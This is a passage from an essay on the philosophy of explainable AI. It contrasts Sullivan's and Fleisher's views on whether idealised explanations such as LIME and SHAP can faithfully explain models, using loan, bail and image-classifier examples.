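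Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone doesn't discredit an explanation, but she objects that Fleisher shows only that these methods aim at idealisation, not that they achieve it. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The simplification was deliberate, like the one in the gas law, but it put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later had to remove it.

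Sullivan proposes checking an explanation in four steps:

- **Purpose:** decide what the explanation is for, such as finding faults in a model or telling an applicant how to get a loan.
- **Practice:** choose a kind of idealisation that suits this purpose, and justify it.
- **Rules:** test whether the explanation meets the standards for that kind.
- **Presentation:** make sure that readers know the purpose and the limits.

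For the third step, she takes Strevens's standard as a working assumption, so an explanation may distort only what makes no difference. She suggests two tests. "Map" requires the explanation and the model to give the same output in every case. "Elimination" requires the model's decision to stay the same after removing any of the inputs the explanation treats as irrelevant. A designer can relax either test to hold only with a certain probability.

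The two tests can disagree, as they do for the first lender. The two-question summary gets some of that lender's decisions wrong, so it fails the strict form of "map". But "elimination" applies to one applicant at a time. An applicant who answers yes to both major questions has at least 18 points and needs only 14, so the summary passes "elimination" for her because removing her other answers can't change the result.

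Another applicant answers yes to the first question, which is worth 10 points, no to the second, and yes to five minor ones worth a point each. She scores 15 and gets the loan. Without the minor answers, she would score 10 and the lender would refuse her. The summary therefore predicts the lender's decision correctly but is wrong that the minor questions made no difference.

The snow explanation would pass if the classifier still labeled the image "wolf" with the animal blanked out. The explanation is meant for finding faults, and Sullivan thinks a probable match may be enough for that. Its readers are developers who know that it is an approximation.

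By contrast, the summary that law students trusted most in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study fails because it hid a bail model's use of race and gender. It would do well on Fleisher's signs, since it was simple, left factors out, focused on facts that the students thought relevant, and closely matched the model's decisions. But it fails "elimination" for any defendant whose classification changes when race or gender is removed. It also fails the purpose step, since it left out what the students most needed to know when deciding whether to trust the model. Fleisher could answer that an explanation is not successful if it wrongly predicts how a change of race would affect the model's decision. A designer would have to test such changes specifically, because ordinary cases would not reveal the problem.

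Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail. She cites a comparison in which the best method's agreement with the model only approached 85%, and LIME's was often lower. She also cites experiments in which researchers hid a model's most important factor from both methods. She knew of no experiment that had run the elimination test, so her conclusion about that test is an inference.

She also finds that an explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true. "You would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt" may be right about the model even if the applicant's gender was the main reason for the refusal. The statement can be useful advice and still mislead the applicant about why the lender refused her. It is good advice only if it is also right about the world, since paying off the debt might reduce her savings and lower her score again.

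Part of the disagreement between Fleisher and Sullivan comes from the standards they use. Fleisher takes his third sign from Potochnik, who allows scientists to leave out factors that make a difference. Fleisher defends LIME for ignoring large changes to an applicant's circumstances, because people can usually make only small ones. Sullivan's elimination test follows Strevens and might reject the same explanation, since removing a factor can be a very large change. She accepts that another kind of idealisation might suit these methods better. One option is to combine several imperfect explanations, as chemists do with incompatible models of chemical bonds. But someone would have to decide how to weigh the explanations when they conflict, and users might find them confusing.

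The presentation step may be the hardest to satisfy. Sullivan points out that the ideal gas law works partly because its users know enough physics to see where it is false. Few loan applicants know that much about a lender's model. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, finds a similar conflict between faithful explanations that no one can use and friendly ones that are only weakly connected to the model. It argues that faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation good. But appeal to readers can't be the only standard either, since the law students were most convinced by a summary that misled them.
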